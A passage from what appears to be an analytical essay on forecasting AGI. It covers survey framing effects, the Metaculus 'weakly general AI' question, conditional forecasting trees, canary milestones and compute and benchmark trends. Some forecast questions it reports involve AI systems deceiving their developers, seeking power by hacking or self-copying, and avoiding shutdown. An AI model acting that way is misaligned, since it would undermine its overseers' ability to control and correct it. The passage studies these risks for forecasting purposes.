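| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. Sarma and colleagues report that changes in framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

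Both medians have moved earlier in each survey, which suggests that respondents expect faster progress. The dates themselves are much less reliable. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, leaving 1,580 in the analysis, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

Experienced forecasters are also sensitive to wording. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar reports how they answered several versions of roughly the same question, some during the tournament and some in a survey afterwards:

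| Event | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, affirms that AGI exists | About 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 |
| One AI system meets four specified tests of ability | 50% by 2060 |
| AGI, meaning that cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour or causes a comparably profound change | 13% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI, meaning that world output in some year is over 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

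Someone could quote the first row as evidence that superforecasters take AGI seriously, or the last as evidence that they dismiss it. The differences are too large to ignore, although the comparison is a little rough. About 30 superforecasters answered the first two questions during the tournament, while 78 answered the other two in the later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy.

The survey also asked for the probability that world output would jump by over 15% by 2100, without calling this transformative AI. The superforecasters' median was 3%, lower than the 3.8% they gave for the same jump by 2070 when it was labelled transformative AI. Experts gave 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, so at least some respondents were probably reacting to the label rather than the definition.

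### The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

A question writer can avoid labels altogether by listing tests. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) does this, and about 1,800 people have forecast the answer. Its author, whom the site lists as Anthony (2020), requires a single AI system that can do all of the following:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell a program from a person by exchanging text messages.
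- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a reader has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, using images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

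Developers can't just combine four specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game.

These criteria are much more precise than "AGI", but they have become less informative over time. The designers of the Winograd challenge wanted to stop programs from succeeding through statistical patterns in large collections of text. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, notes that statistical methods did far better than anyone anticipated. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed at the time.

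The Loebner criterion depends on a prize that now gives judges little evidence to base a decision on. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous" in 2025. The criterion may also be the hardest of the four, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues, because it is the only one in which people look for the system's weaknesses.

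Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thought only the Atari game was left. In his view, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT. The Turing test claim is disputable, and three different models would not meet the requirement for a single system. A trader in a related prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet no because of the Atari game and the single-system rule.

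A company might already be able to train one model to meet all four criteria but see little reason to, because a language model that explores a 1980s video game would make little money. A forecaster therefore has to predict what AI developers will choose to demonstrate as well as what their systems can do.

### Why the Metaculus date moved later

AI systems kept improving on most tests through 2025 and 2026, but for much of that time the Metaculus community's median date moved further away:

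| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 years |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 years |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 years |

A median forecast can move later just because time passes and the event doesn't happen, even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic about AI progress.

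In August 2025 the community gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026. That date passed with the question still open, which ruled out the earlier arrival dates and left 75% of the original probability. Half of that is 37.5%, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival (25% + 37.5%).

The old forecast reached 50% in April 2027 and 75% in June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the forecast reaches 62.5% in November 2028. A forecaster who learned only that the event hadn't happened yet would therefore have moved her median to that date, about a year and a half later. The community's actual median in June 2026 was some months before November 2028.

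This calculation is approximate, since the probability was probably not spread evenly. It also doesn't prove that people moved their forecasts for this reason, because Metaculus users update at different times and new users join. But the passage of time could account for the whole shift without anyone becoming more pessimistic.

A change of mood may explain part of the movement in 2025. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that new reasoning models made very early dates popular at the start of that year, before opinion swung back in the second half. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also shows several well-known forecasters moving their dates later during 2025. But everyone in that comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier, while the Metaculus median was eight months later in June 2026 than in October 2025. The general mood is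 therefore a poor explanation for that eight-month shift.

Alternatively, forecasters may have seen the progress on tests but doubted that it meant much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect human-level AI later don't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. They may just think benchmarks are a worse guide to it. This probably explains some disagreement about AGI in general, but it fits the Metaculus question less well, because that question consists of tests.

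The reasons people record on the site don't help much. In October 2025 the factors with the most votes were a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI studying at an art school in Vienna. A more serious entry about power supplies and export controls had no votes.

The median has since apparently come back to 3 September 2027, in what looks like the latest Metaculus reading. That would put it within five months of where it stood in August 2025. Anyone who had taken the later dates as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been misled.

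### The defence of a vague target

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their probability for AGI over a wide range of years instead of picking sides between early and late dates, because experts have seen much the same evidence and still disagree. Forecasters who do this still have to choose which event to forecast, and there is a good case for choosing a vaguely defined one.

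People usually forecast transformative AI because they want to know how long they have to prepare. A safety researcher, for instance, wants to know the deadline for working out how to make powerful AI do what its developers intend. She could instead ask a question that a judge can resolve, such as when AI will be able to do 99% of today's fully remote jobs. But then she needs a second forecast, of how that date relates to her deadline.

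The second forecast can matter more than the first. Let Y be AI reaching the 99% mark by 2035, and E be the researcher's deadline passing by 2035. Then:

P(E) = P(E | Y) P(Y) + P(E | not Y) P(not Y)

Two researchers can agree on the answer to a precise question, such as whether Y will happen, and still disagree greatly about how much time they have. For example, both might give Y a 50% chance. If one thinks the deadline will have passed with 90% probability if Y happens and 30% if it doesn't, her overall probability that it will have passed is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. If the other puts these figures at 40% and 5%, his is 0.20 + 0.025 = 22.5%.

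The precise question can also lead forecasters to focus on the wrong details. To predict when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs, they have to think about the last few jobs. Perhaps the law requires a human to take responsibility for some of them, or clients want to deal with a person. Those details could move the date by years, but they have almost nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

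Nobody knows exactly what the most important AI systems will look like, so any fixed list of abilities may turn out to be wrong. *Montezuma's Revenge* probably seemed a sensible test of general ability in 2020. A forecaster using the broader idea could drop the game once it stopped being informative, but people forecasting the Metaculus question have to keep it.

There is also some evidence that vague terms refer to something real. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier across several definitions and forecasting methods, though by widely varying amounts. This agreement would be surprising if the terms meant nothing.

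The defence doesn't solve the problem that people use the same words for different events. Ord himself treats this as a serious mistake in the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, as he does the assumption that all of AI's capabilities will arrive together.

Forecasters can reduce the confusion by saying, even loosely, what they mean, including whether the date refers to capability or deployment and whether the forecast assumes that no catastrophe happens first. Survey designers should also ask whether respondents are giving their own impression or have adjusted it towards other experts' views, and whether they are allowing for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down.

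The defence therefore justifies using AGI as a target event, E, but not as an indicator, Y. A target event can be vague because people can prepare for it without knowing exactly when it begins, but they need to be able to recognise an indicator when it happens, preferably while there is still time to act. The safety researcher can sensibly aim to finish her work before AGI, but she has to watch something narrower to find out whether she is running out of time, such as how much AI research AI systems can do without help.

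## Getting indicators from experts: conditional forecasts and milestone maps

Asking experts is one way to start looking for indicators narrower than AGI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) did this with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. Fifteen experts suggested questions for AI forecasters to work on, and twelve of them then rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The quality of different measures of AI performance was among the highest priorities.

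Ratings like these show what experts care about, but an expert can call a question important without expecting the answer to change her mind about anything. Conditional forecasts address this by showing how much each possible event would change a forecast. Milestone maps instead show which achievements depend on which others.

### Building a conditional tree

A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with today's probability of a distant outcome and branches at events that may or may not happen along the way. Each branch ends in a new probability of that outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested the method between May 2022 and October 2023. The outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

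The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A typical interview went like this:

1. The interviewer asked for the person's current probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The interviewee suggested events that could happen by a nearer date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee picked the best suggestion, or combined several.
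4. The interviewer asked what the probability of extinction would be if that event happened.
5. They repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

The team promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. It then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, but never finished wording some of them.

Next, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The team used these answers, along with rankings from five colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered shorter versions of the survey, so each question had only four to six expert answers.

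These answers also fix the probability of extinction if the event does *not* happen. With U for the distant outcome and c for the event:

P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(U | c) P(c)] / [1 − P(c)]

People's conditional forecasts often contradict their other forecasts at first. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance and an event a 20% chance, then say extinction would be 10% likely if the event happened. The chance of both happening would then be 2%, which is more than the 1% they gave extinction overall. The survey software caught answers like this and asked people to revise them.

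### Calculating the value of an answer

McCaslin and colleagues score each question by its value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability, p, has moved from an old one, q. The formula calculates this divergence for each of the two possible answers and weights it by how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is.

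Raw VOI makes it hard to compare people who start from very different probabilities. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance is already nearly certain, so even a perfect question could teach her very little on average. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by the most she could learn, which is the entropy H of her current probability:

Percentage of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI / H(P(U))

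A question that would settle the outcome completely scores 100%, and a question that would never change her forecast scores 0%.

Information theorists call this expected change "mutual information". The table below uses it to compare two invented events for a forecaster who initially gives the target event a 5% probability.

| Chance of the event | Probability of the target event if it happens | Probability if it does not | Mutual information | Percentage of maximum |
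|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0295 bits | 10.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.0123 bits | 4.3% |

The rarer event would multiply her probability by ten, but it is worth less on average, like the long shot in the earlier comparison. Part of the likelier event's value comes from the 80% of cases in which it doesn't happen and her probability halves.

The score measures only how much the forecaster expects to change her mind, and she could be wrong about whether the event justifies that change.

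### What the superforecasters found informative

The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every one of the popular questions. These were the five highest scores, with two of the platform questions for comparison:

| Event | Where the question came from | Average chance | Percentage of maximum VOI |
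|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without any human intending it, and experts think the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 6% | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 16% | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 33% | 1.68% |
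| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking or copying itself | Interviews | 38% | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think someone could eventually make an extinction-level pathogen fairly cheaply | Interviews | 39% | 1.37% |
| Before 2030, a computer passes the long Turing test on which Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor have a bet | Platform | 43% | 0.27% |
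| Before 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in an exam on their own subjects | Platform | 53% | 0.14% |

The Turing test bet scored badly even though its outcome was very uncertain. The superforecasters thought a pass would raise the probability of extinction by only about a tenth. A question about whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster scored 0.00%.

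Among questions with 2030 deadlines, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of events. The team took four high-scoring questions and asked for the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of outcomes, and the probability of extinction given that combination. The average forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its level at the time if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

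Asking about combinations directly was useful, because the forecasts for single events can't simply be multiplied together. Multiplying superforecasters' average increases for the four events would raise the probability of extinction by a factor of more than 1,000, to well above 100%. This is partly because a few extreme answers inflate the averages, and partly because the events overlap as evidence, so multiplying counts some of the same evidence more than once.

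### How far to trust the scores

The ninefold advantage partly reflects how the team chose the questions. Most of the shortlisted interview questions had already scored well with the superforecasters or the stand-in experts, while the team chose the platform questions because many people had forecast them. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical question from the 75 would do nine times as well.

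Eight people is also a very small sample, and a single answer could change the ranking. One superforecaster gave the second-placed event in the table, AI shutting people out of ordinary life, only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Under the formula, that answer scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven average about 0.5% of the maximum, which would put the question in about eighth place. The interview questions' overall advantage is less sensitive to that answer than the ranking is, since without it the ones with 2030 deadlines would still be roughly six times as informative as the platform questions.

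The superforecasters' answers were not very stable either. For the questions with 2030 deadlines, the one-minute scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the scores from the longer survey two months later. Everyone's answers in the quick survey implied a score of zero for the revenue question, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. People may have thought harder the second time, but a government would still want to ask more people, more than once, before basing a monitoring programme on the results.

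The experts ranked the questions quite differently. Their top question was whether the world would reach 2070 without an AI system that is both generally capable and reliably aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. This question scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. On average, the experts thought this outcome would raise the risk of extinction, and the superforecasters thought it would lower it.

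The question's wording could explain the disagreement. It resolves "yes" either if powerful AI exists and is dangerous or if nobody has built powerful AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters had the second possibility in mind.

### Informative about which event?

These scores rate indicators as evidence about human extinction, so they don't rank indicators of transformative AI. A machine that beat physics and mathematics graduate students in their own subjects would be important evidence about whether AI could soon transform science. This indicator scored only 0.14% because the superforecasters didn't think it would be much evidence about whether AI would kill everyone.

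The popular platform questions might do better if the target event were transformative AI. About 48% of the topic labels the team gave to platform questions concerned AI capabilities and investment, compared with 36% for the interview questions. The interviewees had more to say about alignment and harm, which makes sense because they were asked about extinction. Someone interested in economic growth might prefer the platforms' emphasis.

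Lead time is a more basic problem. The highest-scoring event was a disaster that kills over a million people, followed by an inadequate response. That would be powerful evidence of danger, but a government that waited for it would be too late to prevent the disaster, and AI might already have transformed society by then.

The VOI formula does not include time, so it can easily favour events that come too late to be useful. For example, the experts' questions for 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum VOI, against 0.63% for their 2030 questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages were close together, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

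One remedy is to decide how much lead time is needed before scoring any events. A ministry that needs two years to prepare could reject every event it expects less than two years before transformative AI, then compare the rest. A fixed deadline such as 2030 is only a rough substitute. The interviewers found that their standard dates were too late for people who expected rapid progress, and began letting interviewees choose their own dates.

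People's reactions to an indicator can also change what it means. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought a "warning shot", in which AI visibly harms many people, would make extinction more likely, when it might instead frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect society to respond well to this kind of harm. In another of the institute's projects, a group with many of the same people thought that a series of increasingly deadly warning shots would lower the risk, mostly because of the response they would provoke.

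The same could happen with transformative AI. A serious accident caused by an AI system might be evidence that the technology is very powerful, but it could also delay transformative AI if it led to strict limits on new systems. A forecaster needs to decide whether her conditional probability accounts for that reaction.

### Questions that would settle a disagreement

That other project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute brought together people who were very worried about AI and people who were sceptical, including the eight superforecasters from the conditional trees study. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together.

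McCaslin and colleagues measure cruxes by their "value of discrimination", which is how much two people disagree now minus how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. A question with high value of information (VOI) may not be a crux, because its answer could greatly change both people's forecasts and leave them just as far apart.

The ideal crux is a question on which two people expect different answers but agree about what each answer would mean. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if AI systems learn to copy themselves and evade control by 2030, and 1% if they don't. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that AI systems will learn to do this, so her overall forecast is 18.1%. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance, so his is 2.9%. In 2030 they will both move to 20% if it has happened, or to 1% if it hasn't.

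*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that one of the best near-term cruxes the collaboration found was much like Ana and Ben's question. It asked whether an independent evaluator would find before 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected the answer to remove only a small part of their disagreement. Much of the rest was about how quickly the world changes and how hard it would be to control advanced AI, and no single event by 2030 was likely to settle either.

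In both projects, McCaslin and colleagues noticed that sceptics tended to value questions about concrete harm, while worried participants preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. A sceptic who expects engineers to solve alignment as part of their normal work will not learn much from a failed alignment project in 2030, but may learn a lot from a disaster.

The people who will use a list of indicators should help to draw it up. If only worried experts choose the indicators, sceptical officials may see every one of them appear and still not change their minds.

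### From an expert's idea to a question

Turning an expert's suggestion into a precise question can change it considerably. One interviewee proposed "doubling of economic growth rate due to AI" by 2030. For a rich country growing at 2% a year, this would mean growth of about 4%. The finished question required the economy of the United States or the European Union to grow by more than 15% in a year, and software and information services to exceed 15% of American output. These conditions are fairly easy to judge, but the United States could double its growth rate without coming close to meeting them.

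A question can also be easier to satisfy than its writers probably intended. The study summarises its "deceptive AI warning shot" as a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that an AI system behaved deceptively. However, the full criteria also accept a public report by a leading AI company that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour, with no incident or cost required.

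By that standard, the event has arguably already happened. OpenAI's published safety documentation for its o1 models (2024) reported that a monitoring system had flagged a small fraction of the models' answers as deceptive. The superforecasters had given the event a 32% chance of happening by 2030, and on average thought it would roughly triple the risk of extinction. They probably had something more serious in mind than a brief disclosure in a technical document.

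The question about power-seeking could have a similar problem. It requires developers to "disable or destroy" an AI system after the system does something on a list that includes hacking, but it doesn't specify whether switching the system off for a few days would count.

Other questions lose their value because everyone comes to expect the same answer. The most informative platform question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that goal. The question is still open, but almost everyone now expects the answer to be no.

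Most of the other questions have deadlines of 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again starting in 2030, to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would.

### Canaries

Milestone maps address the problem of lead time by identifying developments that have to happen early. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) propose this approach in *Artificial Canaries*. Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. In AI, a canary is a milestone on which many later capabilities depend.

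In interviews, experts first name milestones that AI would have to reach before some important event. Experts then draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever reaching the first would help AI reach the second. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them.

The arrows in a milestone map help show which missing abilities to watch, which a long list doesn't. Suppose experts say that AI lacks a good memory, can't keep learning after training, can't revise old beliefs and can't manage a long project. If a better memory would help with the other three, memory is the one to watch, because progress on it should come before progress on the rest. Managing a long project may matter more to employers, but it would come last.

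Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with a graph of milestones on the way to high-level machine intelligence. They based it on what experts in AI and neighbouring fields considered the main limitations of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. They tentatively picked out three canaries:

- **Symbol-like representations:** AI can form abstract, separate concepts and combine them. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that this might lead to better grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation, as well as more flexible memory.
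- **Flexible memory:** AI can store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant and reuse it. This might allow AI to keep learning and to revise old interpretations when new information arrives.
- **Positing unobservables:** AI can reason about things it can't see directly, such as the forces acting on an object.

### Comparing the canaries with today's systems

Five years later, AI has gained some of the abilities at the ends of the arrows, but it is hard to say whether it reached the canaries first. Language models write grammatical prose, and in 2025 an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. If mathematical reasoning depended on symbol-like representations, then AI must have acquired them, but researchers still disagree about whether neural networks contain such representations. Somebody watching for this canary might have missed it, or AI might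 have reached the later milestones without it.

The evidence on flexible memory fits the graph better. Continual learning was still one of GPT-5's largest gaps on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, roughly as one would expect from the graph if AI still lacked the right kind of memory. But GPT-5 became very capable in other ways without it, so a forecaster who was reassured because this canary had not appeared would have underestimated what AI could do.

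The evidence on unobservables is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can often work out hidden rules from what it sees, but a puzzle score can't establish whether it understands objects and forces.

Some of this difficulty comes from the milestones themselves. "Flexible memory" describes a mechanism, and judges would struggle to agree on when AI acquired it. Precise tests would help, but then the graph would need arrows between tests, and passing a memory test may not make any further advance possible.

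Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had already proposed some more recognisable canaries in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020): AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and AI doctors that can handle a whole case instead of only reading a scan. He rejected the Turing test because human-level AI would already have arrived by the time a machine passed it properly.

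Self-driving cars show the weakness of picking canaries without a map. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in areas where their operators have prepared for them. It isn't obvious whether this counts as reaching the milestone, or what should follow if it does. Companies developed much of the technology specifically for driving, while general-purpose language models improved separately. Anyone drawing a causal graph would at least have had to justify an arrow from driving to human-level AI.

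AI that formulates its own learning problems has remained more useful as an indicator. It is closely connected to the automation of AI research, which could speed up later AI progress.

### Milestones towards automated AI research

More recent interviews offer plenty of material for a map of that route. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewers asked what milestones might show that AI was starting to accelerate its own development, and often followed up by asking what evidence would change the person's mind.

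Coding was the most common answer, coming up eight times. A professor in China suggested watching for AI to write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build AI systems. Others preferred to track how long a task AI can complete by itself. One researcher at a leading AI company wanted to know when AI would handle 40-hour tasks. He thought this might take five more doublings, at about four months each, which would put it in the first half of 2027.

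Participants in five interviews mentioned what Field and colleagues call existence proofs, meaning demonstrations that AI can do something, even if not yet reliably. For example, AI might train a smaller language model almost entirely by itself. A PhD student proposed a harder test, in which AI invents a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a fairly large model. He expected AI to make contributions of this kind within a year or two.

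Other researchers would look at the effect on people's work, such as AI making researchers ten times as productive. One said a major milestone would come when people could no longer understand at all how a model works. His next milestones were models that no longer reason in readable steps, and then models whose achievements people couldn't follow even with the best possible explanation.

These answers aren't a ranking of the milestones, because Field and colleagues didn't ask people how likely each one was or how much it would change their forecast. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, so the counts are weak evidence about researchers in general.

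The interviews suggest where some of the arrows might go. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Someone who holds this view could watch AI write 10,000 perfect lines of code and still think automated research was a long way off. She would want to see whether AI can tell a promising experiment from a waste of computing power.

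Several participants mentioned the ability to judge ideas, for different reasons. One thought self-improvement would require models that can judge and rank their own answers. Another would take runaway progress more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas in fields they hadn't been trained on. A third pointed out that even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few ideas that matter. Judging ideas looks like a good candidate for a canary because AI would need this ability to choose experiments, learn from its own work and direct other AI systems.

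Outsiders may not see some of these milestones. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research systems private, and a fifth expected companies to release them. One forecaster suggested treating this secrecy as an indicator, since companies that stop releasing their most advanced systems may have found something more valuable to do with them.

Precision conflicts with relevance here too. When discussing thresholds that should prompt a response, the same forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it.

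### Putting numbers on a canary

Causal graphs identify events that should come early, but counting arrows doesn't show how informative those events are. A milestone could lead to a dozen others, but we would learn little from it if everyone already expected it next month. Conditional forecasts can show how much we would learn from an event.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and is considering several canaries. The table shows what she could expect to learn from each.

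| Chance that AI reaches the canary | Chance that it does so if transformative AI arrives | Probability of transformative AI if it does | Probability if it does not | Mutual information | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.069 bits | 24% |
| 90% | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0.008 bits | 2.7% |
| 40% | 70% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 0.014 bits | 4.9% |

In the first two rows, transformative AI can't arrive unless AI reaches the canary. The first canary, which AI has a 40% chance of reaching, is very informative, but mostly as a source of reassurance. If AI fails to reach it, she can rule out transformative AI in that period. If AI reaches it, transformative AI is still unlikely, because many other things have to happen too. The second canary is just as necessary, but she would learn little from AI reaching it because she already expects that.

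The third row assumes a 30% chance that transformative AI would arrive without the canary, which lowers the canary's value by about 80%. The experience with mathematical reasoning makes this a serious concern, so experts should spend as much effort on testing the arrows as on naming the milestones.

The two methods could therefore work well in sequence. Experts would draw the graph and choose milestones that leave enough time to act. Forecasters with different views would then estimate how likely AI is to reach each milestone, and how likely transformative AI would be if it did and if it didn't. The work involved would probably limit the number of milestones. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews to produce their questions, and found that experts were much happier to suggest ideas than to give probabilities afterwards. They recommend turning only one or two ideas from each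 interview into full questions, and suggest that language models could do some of the writing and filtering.

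## Tracking what goes into AI systems and what they can do

The main argument for tracking measures such as computing power and test performance is that forecasters can update their predictions many times before anything dramatic happens, because each new reading can be higher or lower than they expected. A forecaster who watches for a milestone may wait years for it, learning in the meantime only that it hasn't happened yet.

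*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an example. Its author works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Early in 2026, the best system METR had measured could complete software tasks that take a person about five hours, succeeding around half the time. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The author's forecasts were only a month old but already seemed much too conservative. An indicator that tracked only whether AI could finish a month-long project would have missed this progress.

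A continuous measure must still meet the same criteria as any other indicator. Successive readings are closely related, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent observations would.

### Computing power and investment

Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power AI companies use to train their leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold every year since 2010. They rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, but by "robust" they mean consistent and independent, not accurate at predicting when AGI will arrive.

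Companies have to order chips and build data centres well before they can train a model, so tracking these inputs gives early warning. They are also hard to fake, since a data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

AI systems need computing power to be capable, but computing power alone is not enough. Its growth is therefore much like an early-warning milestone that everyone already expects AI to reach. Another year of fivefold growth would barely change a forecast, because similar growth has continued for over a decade. If growth fell to 50% a year, a forecaster who thinks progress depends on scale would have good reason to expect transformative AI later.

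Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the resources used to train a model and its performance. For language models, each doubling of computing power or data cuts prediction errors by a roughly constant fraction. But nobody knows how low the errors must be before a model can run a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more, particularly whether models get better at unfamiliar tasks. This indicator would combine a measure of input with a measure of capability.

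Capability can also speed up when the growth of computing power does not, so tracking only computing power can miss the change. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. It found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research.

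Investment is a less direct signal because it reflects what companies believe. Sarma and colleagues estimate that large technology companies spend over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware has since reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026. In the AI boom of the 1980s, the most ambitious project received roughly $500 million over a decade. Companies that risk hundreds of billions of dollars presumably take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously.

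But companies could have other reasons to spend. A company that doubts transformative AI is close may still invest to keep a competitor from getting there first. Sarma and colleagues add that some very rich companies have few other investments that are comparably attractive. The companies that invest most also tend to make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their forecasts aren't independent signals.

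### When a test runs out

Test scores measure AI's abilities more directly, but they don't stay useful for long. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors across the wider FrontierMath collection. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version in September, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections probably explain only a small part of the rise.

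FrontierMath Tier 4 was a very informative test for 14 months, but scores now have almost no room to rise, so a much better mathematician than Astra would get nearly the same score. Easier tests have the same problem. On MMLU, the test of expert-level knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then clustered in the high 80s, and Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models had become equally capable or their developers had all optimised for the same target.

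When a test becomes too easy, researchers usually write a harder one. Scores on the two tests aren't comparable, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no long-term trend to extrapolate. Forecasters therefore can't predict how the models of 2035 will do on tests that haven't been written yet.

### How METR measures a time horizon

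METR's solution is to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time they take a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

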